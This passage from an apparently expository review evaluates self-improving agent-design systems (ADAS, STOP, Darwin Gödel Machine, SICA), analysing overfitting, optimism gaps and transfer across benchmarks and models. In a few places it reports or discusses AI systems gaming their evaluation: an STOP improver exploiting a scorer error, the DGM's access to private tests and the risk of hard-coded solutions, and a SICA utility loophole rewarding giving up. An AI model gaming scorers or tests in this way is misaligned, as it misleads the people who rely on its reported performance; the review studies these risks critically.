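| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Lead over best hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 13.6 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 14.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 3.7 |
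| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 3.0 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are far too large to be explained by this kind of luck. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are about the size that luck could produce. Even if there had been no such selection, the margins of error for the discovered designs' scores on these two benchmarks would overlap with those of the best hand-made designs. The discovered designs beat an existing method that optimises only the wording of the prompt by 2.0 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GPQA.

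Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions in MMLU and GPQA, so a better scaffold can't help much. In reading and school maths, the model has enough knowledge, and its errors are more often slips that a scaffold can catch. This is plausible, and it would mean that searches on knowledge-heavy benchmarks mostly choose between nearly equal designs, where luck affects the choice most.

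### From school maths to other benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested transfer by running the top three agents from the MGSM search unchanged on seven other benchmarks. They report improvements of 25.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of English school maths problems, and 13.2 percentage points on GSM-Hard.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Dynamic Role-Playing | Structured Multimodal Feedback | Interactive Multimodal Feedback |
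|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (search domain) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 47.4 |
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 29.9 |

The gains on GSM8K and GSM-Hard are large, but both benchmarks are closely related to MGSM, which the search used. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The gains show that the agents were not tuned to 128 particular validation questions, but they don't show much about maths in general.

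SVAMP and ASDiv, which other researchers compiled separately, are a better test of that. The best transferred agents lead by 4.1 and 2.6 points, and the margins of error overlap. The hand-made designs already do well on both, which leaves less room for improvement, but this only partly explains the smaller leads. The best transferred agent made 46% fewer errors than the best hand-made design on GSM8K, but only 19% fewer on SVAMP and 24% fewer on ASDiv.

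The strongest evidence for transfer comes from DROP. All three maths agents beat every hand-made design there by 4.6 to 6.1 points, with margins of error below 1 point. They also did slightly better than the prompt that the optimisation method had tuned for DROP. Their lead was less than half that of an agent designed for DROP, but reading comprehension is very different from school maths, and all three agents showed the gain.

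The agents showed no clear gain on MMLU. One scored 1.1 points above the best hand-made design, but the margin of error was about 3 points. The other two scored below that design, and the one that had done best in maths came last, behind all seven hand-made designs. On GPQA, all three agents scored lower than five of the seven hand-made designs, but these differences were also within the margins of error.

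In the caption to their main transfer table, Hu and colleagues write that the discovered agents "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains". But two of the three agents in that table do not outperform the baselines on MMLU. The table also omits GPQA, which appears only in an appendix, with the weaker claim that the agents outperform or match the hand-made designs. The data show only that the maths agents clearly outperformed the baselines on closely related maths problems and on reading comprehension. The other differences are small enough to be noise.

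### From GPT-3.5 to other models

A scaffold can also overfit to the model used in the search. For example, the search may find a fix for a mistake that GPT-3.5 makes, and that fix may be useless to a model that doesn't make the mistake. Hu and colleagues ran their top three ARC agents with three other models.

| Design | GPT-3.5 | Claude-Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made design | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
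| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The three designs' ranking under GPT-3.5 is reversed on each of the other models. On Claude-Sonnet, only the design ranked third under GPT-3.5 clearly beats Self-Refine, a hand-made design in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. The winner of the GPT-3.5 search scores 38.7% on Sonnet, slightly less than Self-Refine and almost 10 points less than the third-ranked design.

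Much of the GPT-3.5 order is probably noise. First and third place differ by only three correct answers out of 300, which is 1 percentage point, and the standard error of that difference is almost 3 points. Another set of runs could easily have produced a different order, so "reversed" is too strong a word.

The three new models all ranked the three designs in the same order, which would happen only once in 36 times if the designs were equally good. The Dynamic Memory agent beat the Structured Feedback agent by 4.7 points on Haiku, 7.0 on GPT-4 and 9.6 on Sonnet. The average lead is about 7 points, with a standard error of 2 if the runs are independent. If the true lead were that large on GPT-3.5 too, the 1-point deficit observed there would be hard to explain. This is evidence of some fit to GPT-3.5, but one comparison on 60 puzzles is not enough to say how much.

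Hu and colleagues also interpret the result as the design fitting the model. They think GPT-3.5 may be worse at evaluating and refining answers and so needs a complex feedback mechanism, while more advanced models benefit from simpler feedback with more refinement. Claude-Haiku doesn't fit this explanation well, because it did worse than GPT-3.5 with all five hand-made designs but still did best with the simpler agent. Another possible reason is that the Structured Feedback agent puts the words of its feedback in random order, which hurts a model more if it can use good criticism. Nobody has tested this, although it would only require fixing one line of code.

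The searched agents transfer well to GPT-4, where all three lead by 7 to 14 points. None of the three leads by more than the margins of error on Haiku, and two have no advantage on Sonnet.

### Does the search learn from its archive?

The results described so far come from the team that developed the method. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran a similar search three times on each of the four non-ARC benchmarks, with the same kinds of models. They chose the final agent by its score on the search set before looking at its score on separate test questions (200 per benchmark, or 160 for GPQA), so the test scores did not influence the choice.

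To test whether the meta agent learns from earlier designs, El and colleagues compared three versions of the search that differ only in what the meta agent sees before it writes a new design. In the first, it sees the whole archive, as in ADAS. In the second, it sees only the seven hand-made starting designs and their scores. In the third, it sees the seven designs with the best scores so far. The table gives the winning design's score on the search set and then on the test questions.

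| Benchmark | Best starting design (test only) | Whole archive | Starting designs only | Seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.4 → 71.9 | 72.5 → 72.6 | 74.4 → 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.4 → 41.2 | 56.2 → 51.8 | 56.5 → 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 74.7 → 66.2 | 76.3 → 67.8 | 76.6 → 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 32.3 → 29.7 | 35.2 → 31.3 | 33.8 → 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 55.0 → 52.2 | 60.0 → 55.9 | 60.3 → 55.2 |

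On the test questions, the version that ignored its earlier designs beat the ADAS version on all four benchmarks. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest is 10.6 points, on MGSM. Even that is somewhat uncertain, because each version was run only three times and scores on MGSM varied by 5 to 8 points between runs. There is no sign that the archive of earlier designs helped.

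A search that never receives the scores of its own designs cannot adapt to the search set. It can overfit only by picking the luckiest of 30 separate attempts. If the ADAS version does no better than such a search, either its feedback carries little useful information or the meta agent makes little use of it. This may also protect the ADAS version from adaptive overfitting. Its average score fell by 2.8 points from the search set to the test questions, compared with 4.1 for the version that did not use its earlier designs and 5.1 for the one that built on the seven best.

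El and colleagues conclude that building on the best designs leads to further improvement. The version that does this scores highest on the search set, but by only 0.3 points on average. On the test questions, it scores 0.7 points lower than the version that ignores earlier designs. Neither difference means much with three runs, but the conclusion relies on the search-set scores, which the search was optimizing.

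Scores drop most between search and test on MMLU, by 8.5 to 10.8 points. Luck could account for most of this drop, because the highest score among 30 equally good, independent designs on 128 questions would be about 8 points above their true accuracy. The test questions may also have been harder than the search questions. Separating these explanations would require the search-set score of the best starting design, which the table does not include.

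The gain on MGSM was much smaller in the repetition. The best starting design scored 38.4%, close to the original 39.0%, but the ADAS version averaged only 41.2% instead of 53.4%. Large variation between runs explains this 12-point difference better than luck in choosing the winner, which would have added at most a few points. A single run of the search is a poor measure of what the method can do. Hu and colleagues got 67.5% on MGSM when they started with an empty archive, 14 points more than in their main run. They suggest that having no ready-made patterns encouraged a broader search, which agrees with the later finding that the archive doesn't help. On the other three benchmarks, however, the empty start did slightly or moderately worse.

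### When does a searched agent pay for itself?

A run of Meta Agent Search cost about $300, or $500 for ARC, mostly to test the candidates. The discovered agents also tend to make more model calls, so they cost more per use. El and colleagues asked how many questions an agent has to answer before its cost per correct answer falls below that of the best starting design.

Let C be the one-off cost of the search, c the cost of one answer from the searched agent and a its accuracy. Let c₀ and a₀ be the same quantities for the starting design. After n questions, the searched agent has cost C + nc and has answered na of them correctly. Setting its cost per correct answer equal to c₀/a₀ and solving for n gives the break-even point:

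n = C / (c₀a/a₀ − c)

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the searched agent never breaks even, because it costs at least as much per correct answer even when the search is free. On MGSM, for example, the best starting design had a test accuracy of 38.4%, and the agent found by the version without an archive had 51.8%. The searched agent gave 35% more correct answers, so to break even it would have to cost less than 35% more per question.

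El and colleagues found a break-even point only for DROP and MMLU, at about 15,000 questions, and only for the version that ignored earlier designs. In every other case, the searched agent never became cheaper per correct answer. The ADAS version did worst on this measure too. Its agents were the most expensive to run, and each new design cost more than the last because the prompt included a growing archive.

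This criterion gives every correct answer the same value. As El and colleagues acknowledge, it suits situations in which someone can check answers cheaply and ask again after a failure. A hospital or a bank, however, might pay a great deal for 13 more correct answers per hundred questions. The criterion still shows that a higher benchmark score may come from spending more on each question, which a search that rewards only accuracy does not penalize.

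### Other tests of automated agent design

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ADAS and a newer search program, ShinkaEvolve, with a method that does not learn. This method asks a language model for 50 scaffolds independently and keeps the one with the best validation score. All three methods designed scaffolds for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with GPT-4.1-nano as the model inside the agents. The comparison also included a hand-made scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the majority vote.

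The scaffolds from all three search methods lost more than 10% in accuracy between the validation and test problems, while the majority vote lost only about 5%. The test problems came from a later year and were probably harder. That would explain why every scaffold lost accuracy, but not why the searched ones lost at least twice as much. The extra loss is a sign of an optimism gap. The independent samples had no access to earlier scores, so picking the best of many noisy scores was enough to cause their extra loss, without adaptive reuse.

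Gideoni and colleagues blame the small validation sets, which typically contain about 100 questions, including repetitions, because each evaluation of a scaffold costs between $1 and $10. In their experiment, all the searched scaffolds generalised worse than the majority vote. A test of automated design should therefore include a simple hand-made scaffold with a similar budget per question. Voting is not always best, though. In the original ADAS experiments, sampling five answers instead of one raised GPT-3.5's score on MGSM by only 0.2 points, while the searched agent scored 25 points higher than the single answer.

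If few changes to a workflow help, noise will have more influence on which one wins. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, measured how much different arrangements of agents helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, after tuning the prompts for each arrangement. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several pieces of information, letting agents debate improved results by 3%. The other arrangements did not help or made results worse. Improving a single agent's prompt also used tokens more efficiently than adding agents with standard prompts. Zhou and colleagues built a rival search method on these findings and report that it beats earlier automatic methods. Because they have an interest in that comparison, it is weaker evidence than their measurements of individual parts.

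Stronger models have not removed the difficulty. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) let coding agents develop new agents for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Only 5 of 39 configurations exceeded the average of the corresponding human-built baseline, and 4 of those 5 used Claude models. No meta agent fully surpassed the baseline on GPQA or SWE-bench. The set-up differs from Meta Agent Search, so this does not replicate the ADAS experiments, but it suggests that the seven or so hand-made designs in the ADAS paper were easier to beat than the scaffolds people build when they work seriously on one benchmark.

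### STOP on new instances of one problem

STOP searches for something more general than a single agent, and Zelikman and colleagues first tested it on the problem used in the search, learning parity with noise. Each label in this problem depends on whether a hidden subset of the 10 bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A program has only a short time to predict the labels.

With GPT-4, STOP's average score over five runs on 50 fresh test instances rose in the first one to three rounds of self-improvement. The average includes every run, so the gain doesn't come from selecting a lucky one. It also can't come from memorising the 20 search instances, because the test instances are different. However, the test covers only new instances of the same problem.

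The starting improver scored about 61% with GPT-4. A simple variation that uses all the permitted calls and keeps building on its best result scored 64.2%. Some improvement is therefore possible just from using the full budget, without the model inventing anything.

With weaker models, self-improvement lowered scores. Zelikman and colleagues did 25 runs with GPT-3.5. The average score fell, and only three runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation. One typical failure with GPT-3.5 was a strategy that replaced random strings in a program. This did little damage to the short programs for the parity problem but ruined the improver's longer code.

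These losses occurred because GPT-3.5 wrote bad improvers and STOP has no rule that would have kept the old one. They are not overfitting, in which the score on the search tasks rises while true performance lags behind. Whether a self-rewriting scaffold improves or gets worse can therefore depend entirely on the frozen model inside it.

### STOP on five new problems

To test transfer, Zelikman and colleagues took one improver that had done well on the parity problem after four rounds and applied it, without further changes, to five new problems. In 3SAT, a program has to find values that make a logical formula true, and in maxcut, it has to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The other three are a string puzzle from a programming competition, a variant of the quadratic assignment problem (placing facilities at low cost), and the parity problem without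 noise.

| Problem | Initial solution | After the starting improver | After the improved improver | Gain over the starting improver (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

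The improved version did better on all five new problems. The gains ranged from 53.9 points on 3SAT to 1.5 on quadratic assignment, and the table gives no margins of error. The test is still cleaner than the ARC comparison in one respect, because the researchers picked the improver for its performance on the parity problem, without using its results on the new problems.

This result is less surprising given that STOP leaves the parity problem out of the language model's prompt while the improver rewrites itself. The prompt has only placeholders for the task and its solution, so the model can't add a hint about parity to the improver. Nearly everything it writes has to be a general method, such as keeping a list of the best solutions or varying the sampling temperature. ADAS does tell its meta agent what the benchmark is, so the agent can write advice for that domain.

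Hiding the task does not rule out all fitting, because the scores still depend on the task. An improver that suits short programs with a fast scorer will score well on parity, even if the model that wrote it was not shown the task. GPT-3.5's random string replacements, for example, are tolerable only for short programs. All five new problems are also small algorithmic tasks that can be scored quickly, so an improver adapted to such tasks would pass this test. Zelikman and colleagues expect that open-ended or expensive tasks would need further work.

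The table's comparison has two other limits. First, its only baseline is the starting improver. It leaves out the simple variation that uses up its budget, which did better than the starting improver on the parity problem, so some of the gain on the new problems may come from more attempts, as with the ARC agent's 41 calls. Second, every improver can call the scorer while it works on a problem, and under STOP's objective the same scorer then judges the finished solution. An improver that calls the scorer more often has more chances to find a solution that is merely lucky, or one that exploits an error in the scorer, as happened at least once on the parity problem. Testing each finished program on fresh instances would show how much of the gain on the new problems comes from such solutions.

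## How much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain survives outside its search tasks?

On the tasks used in the search, the best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) found after 80 rounds solved 50.0% of SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent, and 38.0% of Polyglot, up from 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, on each other's benchmarks and with other language models. The agents doubled the starting agent's score in some of these tests but barely improved on it in others.

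Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024, wrote the code changes in both experiments. It also attempted the tasks on SWE-bench, where the system scored each child on 10, 60 or 200 tasks. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks. The system first scored each child there on ten tasks, and a child that solved more than 40% of them went on to a list of 50. One Python exercise is on both lists, so the search used 59 different tasks. The scores of 14.0% and 38.0% correspond to 7 and 19 of the 50.

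### Removing parts of the search

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the DGM to find out which parts matter. In the first, shown in the row below the full DGM, the starting agent writes every change, as the fixed meta agent does in ADAS, so a better scaffold never helps write the next one. The "greedy" version always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The version without an archive builds on the latest agent that can still edit code.

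| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On Polyglot, the full DGM solves five more of the 50 tasks than the version with a fixed meta agent and four more than the greedy version. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times and report a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits final scores of 19, 21 and 21 tasks. If the reduced versions vary as little, these leads are larger than the variation between runs. But the close agreement between runs is not evidence against overfitting, because the winning agent's score in each run probably owes something to luck, and all three scores can be too high by a similar amount.

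The full DGM also had more candidates to choose from. On SWE-bench, 41 of its 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) in the run with a fixed meta agent. If all agents were equally good, the highest score among 41 would exceed the highest among 26 by only about one point, so the extra candidates can't explain a lead of 11 points. However, a run with a fixed meta agent or without an archive cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a full run.

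All scores in the table come from tasks that the searches used. With o3-mini, 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, so running the best agent of a reduced version on the whole benchmark would have cost less than $20. Without those runs, it is unclear how much of the DGM's 8-to-10-point lead on Polyglot would remain on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also assume that higher-scoring agents are better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) singles out this assumption in such searches.

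### The full Polyglot benchmark

Polyglot provides the most direct measure of the DGM's overfitting, because Zhang and colleagues ran both the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark. The starting agent solved 14.2% of all tasks and the best agent solved 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. That is almost a third smaller than the 24.0-point gain on the 50 search tasks.

This understates the loss because the full benchmark includes the search tasks, which Zhang and colleagues drew from it at random. Estimating the success rate on the other tasks requires the benchmark's size. The following calculation assumes 225 tasks, because six of the seven percentages the DGM paper gives for full Polyglot correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 225, and the seventh differs only in rounding.

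| Tasks | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 search tasks | 7 (14.0%) | 19 (38.0%) | 24.0 points |
| Full benchmark, 225 tasks | 32 (14.2%) | 69 (30.7%) | 16.5 points |
| The other 175 tasks | 25 (14.3%) | 50 (28.6%) | 14.3 points |

On the 175 tasks outside the list of 50, the best agent solved twice as many tasks as the starting agent. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain is only 60% as large as on the search tasks, an optimism gap of nearly 10 points.

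The subtraction assumes that the agents solved as many of the 50 search tasks in the full run as they had during the search. If Zhang and colleagues ran every task again, the best agent will have solved fewer of the 50 the second time, because some of its earlier successes were lucky, and more of its 69 solutions will have come from the other 175 tasks than the subtraction implies. In the extreme case, it would have solved 30.7% of each group, and the optimism gap would be about 7.5 points.

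The estimate also counts nine of the ten screening tasks as unseen, although the search used them to decide which agents to test further. The best agent must have solved at least five of the ten, so at least four of these nine. That leaves 41 to 46 solved among the 166 tasks that the search never used, or 25 to 28%. If the best agent did at least as well on the nine as the starting agent, the gain on the 166 tasks was between 10 and 15 points. On these assumptions, roughly half of the 24-point gain carries over to those tasks.

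The gap between the best agent's 38.0% on the search tasks and 28.6% on the others has a standard error of almost 8 points, so its exact size is uncertain. Easier search tasks probably don't explain the gap, since the starting agent did equally well on both groups, although 7 out of 50 is an imprecise measurement. Choosing the winner partly for a lucky score could produce a gap this large without any adaptive reuse. The gap is also similar to the inflation of about 7 points that Hu and Tang measured with 64 reused questions.

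Some of the 166 tasks outside the search are probably also exercises that the search had already used in another language, because Polyglot contains many exercises in more than one language. The list of 50 search tasks includes the exercise "wordy" in Python, Java, JavaScript and Rust, for example, and several others in two languages. If the search adapted to those exercises, the estimate for unseen tasks is too favourable.

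### No unseen tasks on SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues give no comparable result for SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the search used at most 200 of them, which leaves at least 300 for a test on unused tasks. At the paper's rate of $350 for 60 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing an agent on 300 tasks would cost about $1,750, or somewhat more for the best agent. That is a small addition to the search's $22,000 cost.

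Luck in choosing the winner probably explains only a few points of the 30-point gain. The winner's score is based on 200 tasks, so its standard error is about 3.5 points, and only agents that ranked in the top two were eligible for the last 140 tasks. A separate score on those 140 would have been informative because far fewer agents attempted them, although they are not a proper held-out set, since their results were used in choosing parents.

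The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. The 200 tasks come from only three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to the lists in the appendix, 153 are from Django (a web framework), 25 from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and 22 from Astropy (an astronomy library). The first 60 tasks come only from Django and Sphinx. An agent could pick up habits that suit Django, such as a particular way of finding and running its tests, and these would raise its score on most of the 200 tasks without helping much in other projects.

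The 200 tasks don't seem unusually easy. OpenHands, then the highest-scoring open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 53.0% of the whole benchmark and 51.0% of these 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues call the DGM's 50.0% comparable. But the DGM chose its agent by scores on these tasks, whereas OpenHands' developers had no reason to favour this subset. A fair comparison would need the DGM agent's score on the other 300 tasks, where OpenHands solved about 54%.

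### From one benchmark to the other

The table below lists all the numerical results for the two best agents. In the tests across benchmarks, the starting scores show that the agents used o3-mini on Polyglot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, search tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
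| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, full | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, search tasks | o3-mini | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, full | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
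| Polyglot | Polyglot, full | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, only four tasks fewer than the agent that evolved on Polyglot. That is close to the Polyglot agent's estimated 28.6% on tasks outside the 50 used in its search. So 80 rounds of search on SWE-bench helped with new Polyglot tasks about as much as 80 rounds on Polyglot did.

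The SWE-bench agent's 14.7-point gain on Polyglot is the best evidence that the DGM finds generally useful improvements. The search selected the agent using only SWE-bench scores, so the gain can't come from selecting for lucky Polyglot scores or from hints about particular Polyglot tasks. The gain is also almost four times its standard error.

The transfer in the other direction is much weaker. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Both percentages fit 200 tasks, which would make it 49 solutions against 40. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

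√(0.245 × 0.755 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. The gain of 4.5 points is barely larger than that. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much more than a quarter of the time.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The nine extra solutions would be significant at the 5% level only if the agents' results differed on fewer than about 20 of the 200 tasks. So few differences are unlikely, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, where even the same agent gives different answers from run to run. The result is compatible with either a modest real gain or none.

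Zhang and colleagues write that "consistent performance gains across benchmarks" support general skill acquisition rather than overfitting. The gains are in the same direction, but only one is clearly larger than the noise. The difference is probably due to the kind of work each benchmark requires. SWE-bench tasks may involve changes to several files in a large codebase, while most Polyglot tasks ask for one file written from scratch. A search on the harder SWE-bench tasks may find tools that also help on Polyglot, but a search on Polyglot doesn't reward better navigation of a large codebase.

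### With other language models

The evolved SWE-bench agent's advantage over the starting agent grew when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, the gain was 10 points, about twice its standard error. The gain therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these tests used the same 200 tasks that had scored the agents during the search, so they do not show whether the gain transfers to new tasks.

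Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting agent, but nearly 10 points better with the evolved one. The scaffold, not the model, probably held the starting agent back. Its editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file, which is clumsy and error-prone in a large codebase. The search fixed this by adding tools that show selected lines and replace individual strings. That is a real improvement, but part of the 30-point gain reflects how basic the starting agent was. Zhang and colleagues had kept it simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

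On Polyglot, changing the model removed nearly all of the gain. With either version of Claude, the evolved agent solved only about three more tasks than the starting agent. The standard error of each difference is about 4.4 points, so the true gain could be zero or several points, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the 16.5 points gained with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. Their SWE-bench results support this conclusion, but their Polyglot results suggest that most of the gain on that benchmark was specific to o3-mini.

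On Polyglot, the choice of model mattered as much as the whole search. With the starting agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0% of the tasks, slightly more than o3-mini solved with the evolved agent. Perhaps o3-mini used the starting agent's tools badly, or often stopped without a usable change, and the search corrected this. Claude may not have had this problem, particularly on short, self-contained exercises.

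If the scaffold mainly compensates for weaknesses in o3-mini, the transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is less impressive than it looks. That test used o3-mini, and both evolved agents may have fixed the same weakness. For example, an early change to the SWE-bench agent makes it retry after producing an empty patch, which would help any model that tends to finish without editing a file. Running the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with Claude would help settle this. A gain of 10 points or more would be strong evidence of general skill, while a gain of one point would suggest that the scaffold mainly compensates for o3-mini.

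### Across programming languages

Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that used only Python tasks from Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on tasks in the other languages. It did slightly better on Python and worse on the other languages than an agent from a search on all languages, which is a small sign of specialisation. But the agent still did far better on those other languages than both the starting agent and Aider, a coding agent that people had been developing against Polyglot for over a year.

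Most of the improvement found on Python tasks was therefore not specific to Python. This fits the kinds of changes the DGM makes, such as a better editing tool, which works on C++ files as well as Python files. But some of the exercises in other languages are probably the same ones the search used in Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain holds for unfamiliar exercises. The DGM paper also doesn't describe testing this agent with models other than o3-mini.

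### Private tests in the diagnosis prompt

On SWE-bench, o1 could read the private tests for a failed task when it proposed a change to the agent. The prompt includes a note that the agent can't see these tests during evaluation and a warning against hard-coding details of a particular repository.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score well by hard-coding solutions. They respond that they found no sign of memorised tests in the logs and code changes, and that the improvements often transfer to other tasks and models. This response concerns the two coding benchmarks, not a separate experiment on using the DGM to reduce hallucinated tool use.

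Inspecting the code is a good way to rule out crude memorisation, because a table of stored solutions would stand out. The documented changes look nothing like one. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement from Sakana AI, a company involved in the work, lists a step that validates patches, better file viewing and editing, and a procedure that generates several solutions and ranks them. Any of these could also help with programming tasks outside SWE-bench.

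A change can still fit the benchmark without referring to any task in it, as the patch validation does. If the evolved agent has changed only test files, it rejects its work, undoes the changes and starts again, for up to three attempts in total. SWE-bench tasks require repairs to source code, so a patch that contains only tests can't solve them. In ordinary software development, however, people often ask for additional tests, and this agent would treat a correct response as a failure. Testing on more SWE-bench tasks would not reveal the problem, nor would testing on Polyglot, where solutions also go in source files.

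Inspecting an agent also does little to reveal gains that came from luck, because a prompt that happened to work well on 50 tasks looks no different from one that works well everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found nothing suspicious in the code, but almost a third of the Polyglot gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

The transfer results with other models don't show how much of the gain survives outside the search tasks, because they were measured on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. If a hint from a private test had entered the scaffold, it would have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same task too. The Polyglot result is better evidence, since SWE-bench's private tests contain no solutions to Polyglot exercises. It makes it implausible that the SWE-bench agent's whole gain came from leaked tests, but it doesn't show how much of the 30 points would remain on SWE-bench tasks that the search didn't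 use.

Measuring the effect of the private tests in o1's prompt would take a second search without them, followed by a run of both winners on the 300 unused tasks. If the winners did equally well there, the private tests would have done no harm. If the original winner was ahead only on the 200 search tasks, its lead would have come from those tests or from luck.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

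*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system that resembles the DGM but always uses the best agent so far to write the next version. Zhang and colleagues modelled their greedy version of the DGM on it. In SICA's main run, which lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000, the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a fixed random sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with no unseen tasks for comparison.

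The benchmark set also included 50 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench and two kinds of task that the agent had put together at the researchers' prompting, one on editing files and one on finding where a piece of code is defined. The researchers scored every version of the agent on these same tasks and used the scores to choose which version wrote the next one. Robeyns and colleagues report no scores on other SWE-bench tasks or other benchmarks, and no tests with different models.

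The 53% score is the highest of 16 on the same tasks. From round 9 to round 15, the scores were 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51%, averaging about 45%. At that level, a single score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points. The improvement over the starting agent is too large to be noise, but a typical late version gained about 28 points, compared with 36 for the best. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 65% to 71%, a difference of about three questions, which luck could easily explain.

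Some of the gain may also depend on the conditions of the test. SICA compares agents by a utility that combines the benchmark score p, scaled from 0 to 1, with the cost and time per problem:

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Robeyns and colleagues' system stops an agent after 300 seconds and halves its utility score for that problem. They note that this limit may have lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. An agent with more time might have gained less from those changes. Testing on new tasks would not show this unless the time limit also changed.

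The formula also means that the agent with the highest utility is not necessarily the one that solves the most tasks. An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets a utility of 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem but uses almost all of the permitted money and time. There is no sign that SICA exploited this loophole. Its average cost per problem fell only from $1.91 to $1.70 and its average time from 130 to 115 seconds, while its SWE-bench accuracy tripled.

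In round 9, the agent built by Robeyns and colleagues gave itself a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of the code. Its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47%, and its score on finding definitions rose from 33% to 40%. The researchers suggest that the tool may have exploited their benchmarks being mostly in Python. It would probably help with other Python tasks too, but they did not test it on other languages. Zhang and colleagues did run such a test on the agent from their Python-only search.

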